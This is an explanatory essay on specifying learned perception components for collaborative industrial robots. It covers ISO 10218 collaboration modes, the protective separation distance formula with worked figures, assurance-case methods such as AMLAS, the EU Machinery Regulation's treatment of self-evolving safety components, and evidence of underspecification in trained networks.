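# Specifying machine-learning components for safe human-robot collaboration when data is the only ground truth

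## What is human-robot collaboration, and what do learned components do in it?

Human-robot collaboration is work in which a person and a moving robot share a space and a goal. In industry the robot is usually an arm fixed to a table or the floor, without the fence that traditionally keeps people out of a robot's reach. The arm might hold a part while a worker fastens it, or pick objects from the conveyor belt where the worker stands. Manufacturers want this arrangement mainly for its flexibility. Small and medium-sized firms often find a robot arm uneconomical because they produce in small batches (*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*), but a person working beside the arm can handle the changes between batches.

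A robot that works without a fence needs another way to avoid hurting people. It may have to detect where a person is, identify the object on the belt and predict what the person will do next. Engineers increasingly use learned components for these tasks. These are parts of the robot's software whose behaviour comes from fitting to data instead of from programmed rules. Semeraro, Griffiths and Cangelosi (2021), in *Human-robot collaboration and machine learning*, searched three databases for publications from 2015 to 2020 and kept only physical experiments with a real person in which a learning algorithm changed what the robot did. That left 45 papers, 3 of them from 2015 and 16 from 2020.

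### The robot standards and their three modes

The main safety rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218. Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer, and Part 2 is for the integrator, the firm that builds the robot into a working installation. The current edition of Part 2, published in February 2025, covers an installation from design to disposal but excludes medical robots, household products and service robots that the public can access (ISO, 2025).

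*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2025 editions with those of 2011. The old Part 2 defined a "collaborative robot", a machine designed for working with people. The new edition replaces that term with "collaborative application", a robot task in which a person and a moving robot share a workspace. The application includes the workpiece, the task program and the surrounding machines as well as the arm. The integrator has to assess the risk of the whole application, because a slow, padded arm that is fairly harmless by itself can be dangerous when it holds a knife.

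The new Part 2 also took over most of ISO/TS 15066, a separate technical specification of 2016 that had supplied the details for shared workspaces. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists the three modes of collaboration that Part 2 now names:

- Hand-guided control: the operator moves the arm by hand and the arm yields.
- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows or stops to keep a minimum distance from people.
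- Power and force limiting: contact may happen, but the robot must stay below limits on force and pressure.

Older texts, including *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, list a fourth type, the safety-rated monitored stop, in which the robot stands still while a person is in the workspace. The 2025 editions instead list "monitored standstill" as one of their safety functions.

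These modes differ greatly in how much the robot has to perceive. Under power and force limiting, the integrator's main concern is what happens on contact. The 2025 standard gives separate limits across 29 body regions for quasi-static contact, such as a hand clamped against a table, and transient contact, such as a push to an upper arm that can move away. A robot that stays within those limits can be safe without any camera, but it has to move more slowly. Hartmann and colleagues expect that faster applications will often do better with speed and separation monitoring, which depends on continuously locating the nearest person.

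A common version of it uses a laser scanner and no learning at all. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a horizontal scanner watches an inner protective field and an outer warning field. Let $d$ be the smallest measured distance between operator and robot, $d_0$ the boundary of the protective field and $d_1$ that of the warning field. The controller multiplies the robot's normal speed by a factor that is 0 up to $d_0$, 1 beyond $d_1$, and in between

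$$s(d) = \frac{d - d_0}{d_1 - d_0}$$

So a person halfway through the warning zone halves the robot's speed, and one who steps into the protective field stops it.

### A sorting cell

The following sections use a small sorting cell as their running example. *Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks* (Adigun, Camilli and colleagues, 2021) describes the cell, in which a robot arm sorts objects from a conveyor belt while an operator works in the same space. In the paper's simulation of the cell, a vision sensor feeds a neural network that detects the objects and the operator's hands. The cell belongs to the ARENA laboratory of Fraunhofer Italia, a research institute in Bolzano.

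The same laboratory has built a robot called CORAL that does the same job and is very probably the physical counterpart of the simulated cell. Fraunhofer Italia's *CORAL* describes the robot's purpose as flexible sorting, learned by imitation "without the need for a programmer". The doctoral dissertation *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) explains how it works. A colour camera hangs above the belt. Software separates each object from the background and computes its colour histogram, a count of how much of each colour it contains. A classifier uses the histogram to assign the object to one of three boxes, labelled red, green and blue. Meanwhile, a depth sensor tracks the operator's skeleton so that the system can register which box the operator reaches for.

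At first the operator does the sorting, and each object placed in a box becomes one more training example. The classifier updates itself after every example and attaches a probability to each of the three boxes. If the highest probability reaches a threshold $K$, the arm sorts the object alone. If it falls short, the system asks the operator to do it and learns from the answer. The dissertation sets the threshold for $n$ classes at

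$$K = \frac{1}{n} + 0.5 \times 10^{-(\lfloor \log_{10} n \rfloor + 1)}$$

which for three boxes is 0.333 + 0.05, or about 0.38. That is very permissive. Pure guessing among three boxes would give 0.33, so the arm will act on a classifier that is barely leaning one way. The purpose of $K$ is to stop the system from stalling when two classes are nearly tied, and for sorting coloured objects that may be good enough, since a mistake puts a block in the wrong box. Nobody would want a hand detector to run on the same terms.

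### What the learned components are for

Learned components can do at least four jobs in a collaborative robot cell, and the consequences of an error differ greatly from one job to another.

CORAL's colour classifier recognises objects. It also learns the task, which here is the rule about which object goes where, because Fraunhofer Italia's engineers left that rule for the operator to demonstrate. In many other cells, a separate network trained in advance recognises the parts, and the robot learns only the order in which to fetch them.

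Perceiving people means finding bodies and hands in the sensor data. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system in which deep learning locates everyone in the shared workspace, and the robot then runs at the highest speed their positions allow. The aim is to shorten cycle time. Without that information, the integrator has to set a fixed speed for the worst collision possible at that workplace, so the robot moves slowly all day even though that collision is possible for only a few minutes.

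The last job is predicting what the operator will do. In one experiment that Semeraro and colleagues reviewed, a person assembled a chair while the robot predicted the next step and helped. In another, a person touched coloured pads on a table and the robot had to touch different ones without colliding with the person; 94.6% of the trials succeeded. That is a good result for a research prototype, but a failure rate of about one in eighteen would be far too high for safety, although a failed trial need not have been a collision.

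Semeraro and colleagues sorted what the robots had learned into seven categories: human effort, human intention, human motion, the object of interest, the robot's actuation, the robot's decisions, and the task. Most of these are things a robot needs to be a useful partner. Detecting that a person is present is not a separate category. This fits the review's subject, but it means that readers can infer little about safety from the review's success rates.

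The jobs can also share hardware. CORAL's skeleton tracker supplies the classifier with the operator's choice of box, so a tracking error produces a wrong label and perhaps some badly sorted blocks later. If an engineer also used the tracker to decide when the arm must stop, the same error could leave the arm moving towards someone's wrist when it should have stopped.

### Specification, ground truth and safety function

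A specification states the required behaviour for every input in a stated range. In the sorting cell, "Put every red object in the red box" would be a specification if it also defined red, for example as a range of camera values under a given lamp, and said what to do with an object that is half red and half blue. CORAL has no such definition and relies on a classifier that extrapolates from the operator's past choices.

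A specification is formal if its author writes it in a language with defined meaning, such as logic or mathematics, so that two readers (or a program) cannot take it in two ways. Adigun and colleagues formalise the distance rule for their cell as a condition of this sort. A simple version is

$$\text{for every time } t: \quad d(t) \le S_p(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{stop}(t)$$

The controller must command a stop whenever the distance $d$ between the person and the arm is less than or equal to the protective separation distance $S_p$. A few lines of code can check a recording of $d$, $S_p$ and the stop signal for any violation of this rule.

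Ground truth is whatever engineers take as the correct answer when they train or test a learned component. *CAIS-DMA* (Rimawi, Liotta and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator for systems like CORAL in which each data item has a field for the human's choice, and this field "is assumed to be the ground truth". If a tired operator drops a green block in the red box, that block therefore counts as red when the classifier is trained or tested. For a hand detector, the ground truth would typically be outlines that annotators have drawn on camera images. Even if the outlines are accurate, they don't provide a correct answer for images the annotators never saw.

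A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk of injury. The obvious one in the cell is the protective stop, which brings the arm to a halt when a protective device detects a person. IBF Solutions reproduces part of the standard's list of safety functions, each with a default grade of reliability. The protective stop is mandatory at performance level d, one step above the level c set for the emergency stop button. A designer may depart from the default after a more thorough risk assessment. (IBF Solutions calls the annex with this list informative, while Hartmann and colleagues call it normative, that is, binding.)

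CORAL's colour classifier is not a safety function, because a wrong box would not injure anyone, but a learned hand detector is part of one if the protective stop relies on it.

### The protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before a person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 gave a formula for it, which according to Hartmann and colleagues now sits in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) and *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) both reproduce it as a sum of six terms:

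$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first three are distances that the person and the robot travel between detection and the robot coming to a stop. The other three are allowances for sensor errors and late detection.

In an illustrative case, a person walks straight at the arm at $v_h$ = 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the person at $v_r$ = 1.0 m/s. The control system takes $T_r$ = 0.1 s to start braking, and the arm then takes $T_s$ = 0.3 s to stop at constant deceleration.

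| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | the person's travel until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| $S_r$ | the robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| $S_s$ | the robot's braking distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| $C$ | intrusion allowance: how far a body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.20 |
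| $Z_d$ | uncertainty in the person's position | assumed | 0.05 |
| $Z_r$ | uncertainty in the robot's position | assumed | 0.01 |
| $S_p$ | protective separation distance | sum | 1.15 |

The person keeps walking while the robot brakes, so $S_h$ covers both periods and makes up more than half of the total. The 1.6 m/s figure is conventional. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) takes it from ISO 13855, another machine-safety standard, and *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives it as the value to use when nobody measures the person's speed. The braking term includes a factor of one half because, under constant deceleration, the arm's average speed while braking is half its initial speed.

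An integrator can fix $S_p$ once for the worst case or let the controller recalculate it as the robot moves. Recalculating pays off because a slower robot also stops sooner. Suppose the arm in the example moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, at 3.33 m/s². Braking then takes 0.15 s, the person covers only 0.40 m in the meantime, and the sum drops from 1.15 m to 0.75 m. The calculation also runs backwards. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) solves the formula for the highest speed the robot may have when the person is at distance $S$:

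$$v_{\max} = -(v_h + a T_r) + \sqrt{2a\,(S - A) + a^2 T_r^2 + v_h^2}$$

Here $a$ is the robot's deceleration, and $A$ is the sum of the perception allowances, 0.26 m in the example. With $S$ = 0.75 m, the result is again 0.5 m/s. Even as the arm's speed approaches zero, the required distance never falls below 0.42 m, because the person still travels 0.16 m during the reaction time and the 0.26 m of allowances remains. An operator whose hands are at the belt will often be closer than that, and better sensing is the main way to reduce this minimum.

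Published distances vary widely because their inputs do. *Safe physical HRI* gives 1.17 m, and *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* gives about 0.8 m for a small arm moving at 0.5 m/s. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives 0.35 m, partly because it assumes that people in its small workspace move at no more than 0.8 m/s. With the conventional 1.6 m/s and the other inputs unchanged, the result would be 0.53 m. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives 0.236 m for a robot with a top speed of 5 m/s, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty in the person's position. That figure looks too low because it allows 5 cm for braking within 0.1 s, whereas constant braking from 5 m/s would take 25 cm. Such mistakes are easy to find because anyone with the inputs can redo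 the calculation.

### An exact rule about an undefined thing

The rule compares $S_p$ with $d$, the distance to the nearest person. A laser scanner can supply $d$, but it cannot distinguish people from objects, so it counts anything that enters its field, including a trolley. This is too crude for the sorting cell, where the operator's hands and the blocks are on the same belt, within reach of the same arm. An arm that stopped for every object would never pick one up, so the camera system has to tell a hand from a block. No one has written down a rule that decides, for every possible image, whether it shows a hand, so the system relies on a network fitted to images that people have labelled.

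The allowances in the formula do not help much here. $Z_d$ covers errors of a few centimetres in a person's measured position. If the network misclassifies a gloved hand as a block, the system does not register the hand as part of a person, so $Z_d$ does not apply to it and $d$ refers to someone else or to nobody. The controller can then follow the distance rule perfectly while the arm drives into the hand.

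Adigun and colleagues identified this difficulty in a 2021 vision paper, which sets out problems and a research programme more than finished results. They argue that such systems need strong assurances that they comply with requirements, standards and regulations. The robot standards of the time gave no guidance on how to treat machine learning. Hartmann and colleagues list cybersecurity prominently among the main changes in the 2025 editions, but they do not list machine learning. Adigun and colleagues also found it hard to define "acceptable behaviour" for such a system, especially when part of that behaviour depends on what the operator does.

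## Why does proof of compliance need a precise specification?

To show that a machine complies with its safety rules, engineers work down from possible injuries to tests on single parts. At each level they specify what the next level has to do, and somebody later checks whether it does. They therefore have to turn "acceptable behaviour" into requirements that a person or a program can check. Nobody knows how to write such requirements in full for a learned component such as the hand detector in the sorting cell.

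### From hazard to test

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers show compliance with ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety. They first list the hazards, which are states or events that can lead to harm, and rate the risk of each. They set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it into requirements on functions, then technical requirements, and finally requirements on hardware and software. They verify each refinement by checking it against the level above, and they test the finished part by running it and comparing the result with the requirement. All of this goes into a safety case, a documented argument that leads from the finished software back to the hazards. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives much the same sequence for safety-critical systems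 in general.

For the sorting cell, the chain might look like this for the arm's brakes and for the hand detector:

| Step | Brakes | Hand detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The moving arm strikes the operator's hand | The same |
| Safety goal | The arm stands still before a hand can reach it | The same |
| Component requirement | From 1.0 m/s, the arm stops within 0.3 s of the brake command | The detector reports every hand in the camera's view |
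| Test | Run the arm at 1.0 m/s with its heaviest load, command a stop and time it | Show the detector images of hands and count the misses |

The brake requirement contains a number and a range, so anyone with an accurate stopwatch can check it. A few tests also provide a lot of evidence, because stopping takes longest with the heaviest load at the highest speed and the longest reach. If the brakes pass under those conditions, the engineer has a physical reason to expect them to pass in the rest of the range.

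The detector's requirement looks just as definite until someone asks whether a blur at the edge of the picture counts as a hand. Written out, the requirement is

$$\text{for every image } x \text{ in the stated range: } \quad \text{hand}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = \text{"hand"}$$

where $N$ is the network. The right-hand side is perfectly exact, since a computer can work out $N(x)$ for any image. The left-hand side has no definition beyond the images that people have labelled. So there is nothing for a proof to start from, however good the network is.

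An engineer can still prove that if the brakes meet their requirement, the controller obeys the distance rule and the detector reports every hand, then the arm will stop before a hand reaches it. The proof is valid, but nobody can check the premise about the detector without a precise specification of what counts as a hand. Testing gives a miss rate only for the images someone happened to choose, and no requirement determines which images the test had to include. After an accident, investigators may be unable to tell whether the network made a mistake or the annotators had never counted that sort of image as a hand.

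Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, found the same break in car software. The standard assumes that engineers have fully specified every component, a point they credit to earlier work by Spanfelner and colleagues. A training set violates that assumption because it is necessarily incomplete. Engineers can still trace a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians", which is complete in its abstract way, up to a hazard. They can also write careful requirements for the data, but the step between the high-level requirement and the data requirements is missing.

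Salay and colleagues suspected that a complete specification of perception might remain unavailable. A car, like a robot, has to recognise categories that people made, and there is evidence that people define such categories partly by example. They therefore recommended two rules. The standard can require conventional programming for functions that engineers can fully specify. For other functions, such as perception, it should accept machine learning and ask for partial specifications instead of a complete one. Under the first rule, engineers should not train a network to calculate the protective separation distance, because a formula for it exists.

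### How much of a safety standard remains usable

A year later, Salay and Czarnecki tried to put numbers on the loss. ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods, among them code inspection, formal verification and several ways of deriving test cases. How strongly it recommends each method depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade of risk from A, the lowest, to D. The two authors asked which verification and testing methods an engineer could still use if a component had no specification, and which if nobody could interpret its implementation. At a given level, let $h$ be the number of methods that the standard highly recommends and $r$ the number that it merely recommends. Let $h'$ and $r'$ be the numbers of each that an engineer could still use. The score is then

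$$\text{score} = \frac{2h' + r'}{2h + r}$$

Suppose there were only three methods, two of them highly recommended and one recommended. If a single highly recommended method remained usable, the score would be 2/5, or 0.4. Salay and Czarnecki then averaged the scores over the four levels:

| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
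| Specification, uninterpretable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

The scores hardly differ between the levels; the largest standard deviation is 0.03.

Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods can no longer be used. Some verification is still possible because a reviewer who can follow a component's logic may notice that it is bad without a written requirement, since everyone knows, for example, what a pedestrian looks like. Losing interpretability affects verification much more, because inspections and walkthroughs depend on understanding the implementation, but it barely affects testing, which mostly treats the component as a closed box.

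A neural network for detecting hands typically has neither a specification nor an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki did not score that combination, but lacking both can't leave more methods than lacking either one, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods, by weight, would remain.

These figures measure how much of one standard's set of recommended methods still applies. They don't measure how many faults the remaining methods would find or how many people would get hurt. A highly recommended method counts twice as much as a recommended one, whatever it achieves in practice. The authors also judged each method as either applicable or not, with no category in between for methods that work after some adaptation, although the 2017 paper had one.

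The numbers are also out of date, because the analysis is from August 2018 and the car industry has since produced a separate document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800. Robot builders work with other standards, which list different methods and use performance levels where ISO 26262 uses ASILs, so repeating the scoring for a robot cell would give different numbers. Robot builders still depend on a specification, because they also have to refine goals into requirements and check parts against them. One part of the job is easier in a factory because, as the National Academies point out, an industrial robot's surroundings can be reasonably predictable, while a self-driving car's are much less so. An integrator can list the lamps, gloves and belt speeds in a cell, which narrows the range of images but doesn't define what counts as a hand.

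### Arguing for acceptable risk instead

Safety standards have never demanded proof that nothing can go wrong. ISO 26262 defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", which leaves room for the view that a learned component can be acceptable without a complete specification. On this view, nobody needs to define a hand if the detector misses hands rarely enough under stated conditions and the rest of the cell copes with the misses.

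The usual form for such reasoning is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. (A safety case is the same thing applied to safety.) Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, set out a method for building one around a learned component. They call it AMLAS, and it has six stages:

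1. Scoping: engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements fall on the component, and in what environment.
2. Requirements: they translate these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and on its robustness to changing conditions.
3. Data: they state what the data must be like (relevant, complete, accurate and balanced) and collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
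4. Learning: developers train candidate models, record the reasons for their choices and pick one.
5. Verification: testers who are independent of the developers try the model on data that the developers have not used, and add formal proofs where these are possible.
6. Deployment: engineers check that the model still performs on the real hardware, and monitor it in use.

Each stage supplies part of the argument. The argument is written in a standard notation that breaks a claim into smaller claims until evidence can support them, and records assumptions and context beside the claims they apply to. If verification reveals a condition in which the model fails, the engineers go back and change the requirements or gather more data.

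Paterson and colleagues work through an imagined example, a camera system that has to find stop signs. They start from the number of missed signs per 1,000 miles that would be acceptable, for instance in comparison with a careful and competent driver. They then allow for how many signs a car meets, how many frames the camera takes of each and how far away the car must start to brake. The result is a short list of requirements:

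| Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component | Detect a stop sign on the planned path in 95% of frames in which one exists within 80 m |
| Component | Report a stop sign where there is none with a probability below 1% in each frame |
| Component | Place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position |
| Model | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 |
| Model | Keep that score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign |

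The requirements in this list specify how often the detector's output may differ from people's labels, which still serve as ground truth. None of the requirements defines a stop sign. The numbers are illustrative, but they show what sort of precision an assurance case still needs.

The 95% requirement could apply to each sign separately or to all frames pooled. If it is pooled, a detector that finds nineteen of twenty signs in every frame but never finds the twentieth would pass. Using software that looks at several frames before deciding doesn't necessarily fix this. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same sign ten frames in a row would be $0.05^{10}$, or about one in ten trillion, but whatever hides a sign in one frame, such as low sun, probably hides it in the next. A specification that sets an average rate therefore also needs to state how the errors may cluster.

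The limit on false detections has a similar problem with units. With a camera that takes 30 frames a second, an error rate just under 1% would mean a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. The car is usable only if a later component ignores signs that appear in only one frame, so the requirement makes sense only with a description of that component.

Mean average precision poses a harder problem. This score between 0 and 1 falls when a detector misses objects, reports false ones or draws its boxes badly. Developers like it because it is easy to compare. To justify the threshold of 0.90, Paterson and colleagues ask for a check that boxes poor enough to push the score below 0.90 also break the 1.2-metre limit. But a safety argument needs the score to fall below 0.90 whenever the detector breaks the 1.2-metre limit, or an unsafe model can pass. An average over thousands of images cannot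 guarantee this, because one badly placed sign may barely change it.

Paterson and colleagues list several open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements on learned components, how to justify the data requirements from a safety point of view, and how to keep the evidence valid once a system is in use.

The range of conditions also has to be specified exactly. The example names six features of the environment, with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. One data requirement is that there are samples for every viable combination. These combinations cover only the features that someone thought of, and the method explicitly assumes that the wider safety process has found the right requirements. That assumption can be wrong. When hospitals began using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, whose engineers had followed AMLAS, a hazard emerged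 that the designers had not foreseen. The system could classify a tissue sample correctly and still mark too little of the diseased area.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, to emergency braking for pedestrians and, in a study led by Hawkins himself, to wildfire alerts. These applications show that people can fill in the argument for quite different systems, but not that AMLAS makes the systems safer. Paterson and colleagues describe their paper as conceptual and still under evaluation, and their list of applications includes no robot that shares a workspace with a person.

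The National Academies take a similar approach but are more pessimistic about today's components. They accept that a learned component's specification is, in practice, its set of training examples, and that this specification will always be incomplete. To compensate, they suggest that engineers divide the conditions of use into a catalogue of scenarios. For each scenario and component, the engineers then state how much data they need, how the data must vary and what accuracy the component must reach.

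This would help with the pooling problem, because a good average could no longer mask a bad result in the scenario that matters most. In the sorting cell, "the operator clears a jam with both hands under the arm" could have a far stricter error limit than "the operator stands back and watches". The National Academies also want a separate team to write its own data requirements for verification. If several teams independently arrive at similar requirements, this suggests, but does not prove, that the requirements are valid.

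They also demand that a learned component report how uncertain it is, and that these reports be calibrated. This requirement is exact even though it doesn't define what the component has to recognise. When the component assigns a probability of 0.99 to a person heading for one of three places, the person should end up at one of them 99% of the time. A tester can check this against recordings without a theory of where people walk. But the check is statistical, and it holds only if the recordings resemble the situations in which the robot will work.

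That condition is the weak point of the approach, as the National Academies acknowledge. They find that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions nobody can check before deployment, above all that the training data vary in every way that matters. They conclude that current components do not meet safety-critical standards, and that developers must redesign them to hold verified levels of accuracy across all their conditions of use. So they back the scenario method, but their findings give little reason to expect that it could certify a hand detector soon.

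### Where the learned component sits

An integrator doesn't always have to make this argument. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes three uses of AI that place very different demands on a specification.

- AI inside the safety function. In the sorting cell, this would be a learned hand detector that triggers the protective stop. All the difficulties above apply.
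- A conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control. A learned program might steer the arm while a laser scanner stops it whenever anything comes too close. The safety argument then concerns the scanner and the brakes, and both have ordinary requirements.
- AI as a tool for designing a safety function. A learned program might propose where the scanner's protective field should end. An engineer can check the proposal against the distance formula before anyone switches the robot on.

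The hand detector is the only component whose safety proof requires a specification that doesn't exist. This is a strong reason to keep learned components out of safety functions where a scanner is enough, though the sorting cell is a harder case because the scanner can't tell hands from blocks.

TR 5469 describes methods and risks but, as a technical report, contains no binding requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) then began work on a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, to supply requirements. Robot builders have some need for it, since Hartmann and colleagues list nothing on machine learning among the main changes in the 2025 robot standards.

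### What European law requires

The European Union is about to change who must check a manufacturer's evidence. Its Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. Manufacturers can certify most machinery themselves, but the regulation requires third-party assessment for six categories, two of which concern machine learning.

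The European Parliament's summary describes both categories. The first is safety components that use machine learning to ensure a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving". The second is machinery with such systems built in, if the manufacturer has not put the system on the market separately; the assessment then covers only that system. For both, the manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess products, as the minutes of the Commission's Machinery Expert Group (2026) confirm. Manufacturers of products on a different list can avoid this by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, but that option isn't available for these six categories.

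The meaning of "self-evolving" is disputed. CORAL's colour classifier is self-evolving under any definition, because it learns from the operator after every block, but it falls outside the category because it doesn't ensure a safety function. The hand detector does ensure one if it triggers the protective stop. However, its developers would normally freeze it before sale so that its parameters never change in use, and it is unclear whether a frozen detector still counts as self-evolving.

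Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does. The regulation gives no technical definition of the term, and in Intertek's view the system's capability matters, not when it stopped learning. A frozen network's behaviour is unpredictable because it still comes from training instead of from a programmer's rules. The argument makes sense as safety policy, but Intertek sells assessments of AI systems and so benefits from the broad reading. It also refers to "expert interpretations" without naming the experts.

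The argument for the narrow reading is based on the legislation's wording. A network with fixed parameters always gives the same output for the same image, so it is odd to call its behaviour self-evolving. If the legislators had meant all machine learning, they could have left that adjective out. But the narrow reading would exempt most learned safety components, because few of them learn in use. It would also leave awkward cases, such as a manufacturer that retrains its detector every month and sends the new version to its customers' robots. The robots' behaviour would change even though no single version evolves by itself.

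Official guidance may settle how authorities read the term. The European Commission set up five subgroups to draft a guide to the regulation and assigned one of them "AI-powered safety functions". IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Machinery Expert Group approved the first four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November 2026. These cover the security of control systems, seats, vibration and overhead power lines. Even the guide's editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI. The guide will not be legally binding, so a court could still disagree with it.

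Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to products in Section B. The stated reason for the move is to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers will, in principle, no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

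The requirements for high-risk AI in machinery are supposed to move from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the new text, which obliges the Commission to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Regulation through delegated acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under powers from Parliament and Council. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same date the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products start, so the move adds no delay. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards for AI, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act. EUROGIP reads the change as reorganising duties rather than removing them, but warns that the outcome depends on what the delegated acts contain.

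The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects whether the AI Act's new requirements for high-risk systems apply. Under the Act, a safety component in a product counts as high-risk only if the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen hand detector does not need that assessment, the new requirements probably would not apply to it either.

Even if a detector falls under these rules, the law won't supply its specification. Article 15 of the AI Act, one of the provisions that the delegated acts have to reflect, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and obliges the provider to declare it, but sets no figure. The manufacturer will still have to work out and defend how many hands the detector may miss, in which conditions and for how many frames in a row.

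## Why does training data capture only part of correct behaviour?

A manufacturer that cannot define a hand for the sorting cell's detector might instead record 50,000 camera images and pay annotators to outline every hand they see. In practice the outlines replace a specification, but they cover far less than one would, and studying the images does not reveal what is missing.

### Many functions fit the same examples

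Let $X$ be the set of all images the camera could produce under the stated conditions. A specification gives, for every image $x$ in $X$, the set $R(x)$ of acceptable answers, so a network $N$ is correct if

$$N(x) \in R(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

A data set of $n$ labelled images allows only a much weaker check:

$$N(x_i) = y_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

If a function passes this check, changing its answer on an image outside the data produces another function that also passes. When $n$ of the $m$ possible images are labelled and there are $k$ possible answers, $k^{m-n}$ functions fit the data. For example, a toy camera with four black-or-white pixels can produce 16 images. If ten of them are labelled "hand" or "no hand", $2^6 = 64$ functions still fit, one for each way of labelling the other six. With 100 such pixels there are about $10^{30}$ images, so even a million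 labels leave almost all of them unlabelled.

Learning still works because the training procedure favours some of these functions over others, roughly those that treat similar images alike. This preference is often a good guess, but it comes from the network's design and the training settings, and the labels cannot confirm it for images far from the examples. Developers can also require that tiny changes to a labelled image leave the answer unchanged, but this constrains the network only near the examples. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a trained model is correct on its training set more or less by construction, so a good fit there provides no independent evidence and cannot count as verification.

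*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of behaviour, following Stellet and colleagues. Intended behaviour is what people want, for instance that the arm never runs into a hand. Specified behaviour is what they have managed to write down or express in data. Implemented behaviour is what the trained network does. The data can fail to express the intention, for example if they contain no gloved hands. Even when the data express it well, the network can fit them in a way nobody wanted.

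### Equal scores, different networks

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied how much networks can differ when they fit the same data equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about the same on held-out data (examples not used for training).

The team, mostly at Google, trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that starts the computer's random choices. The team also made 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, from a common starting point. For these, they varied the seed and the method of setting initial values in the last stage of training. They tested all the copies on artificially damaged photographs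 and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
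| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of each model had almost the same accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs. On pixelated photographs, the spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies was more than twenty times as large. Held-out accuracy did little to predict which copy would be most accurate on damaged images, since the confidence interval for every such correlation included zero. The copies also made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers on 24.5% of ImageNet photographs and 50.9% of ObjectNet photographs, counting only the kinds of object found in both datasets.

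In one of the team's medical experiments, ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in their random start, varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for images from the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed on images from the fifth. If an integrator switched to a different type of camera above the conveyor belt, the installed detector might therefore perform worse where an identically trained one would have coped.

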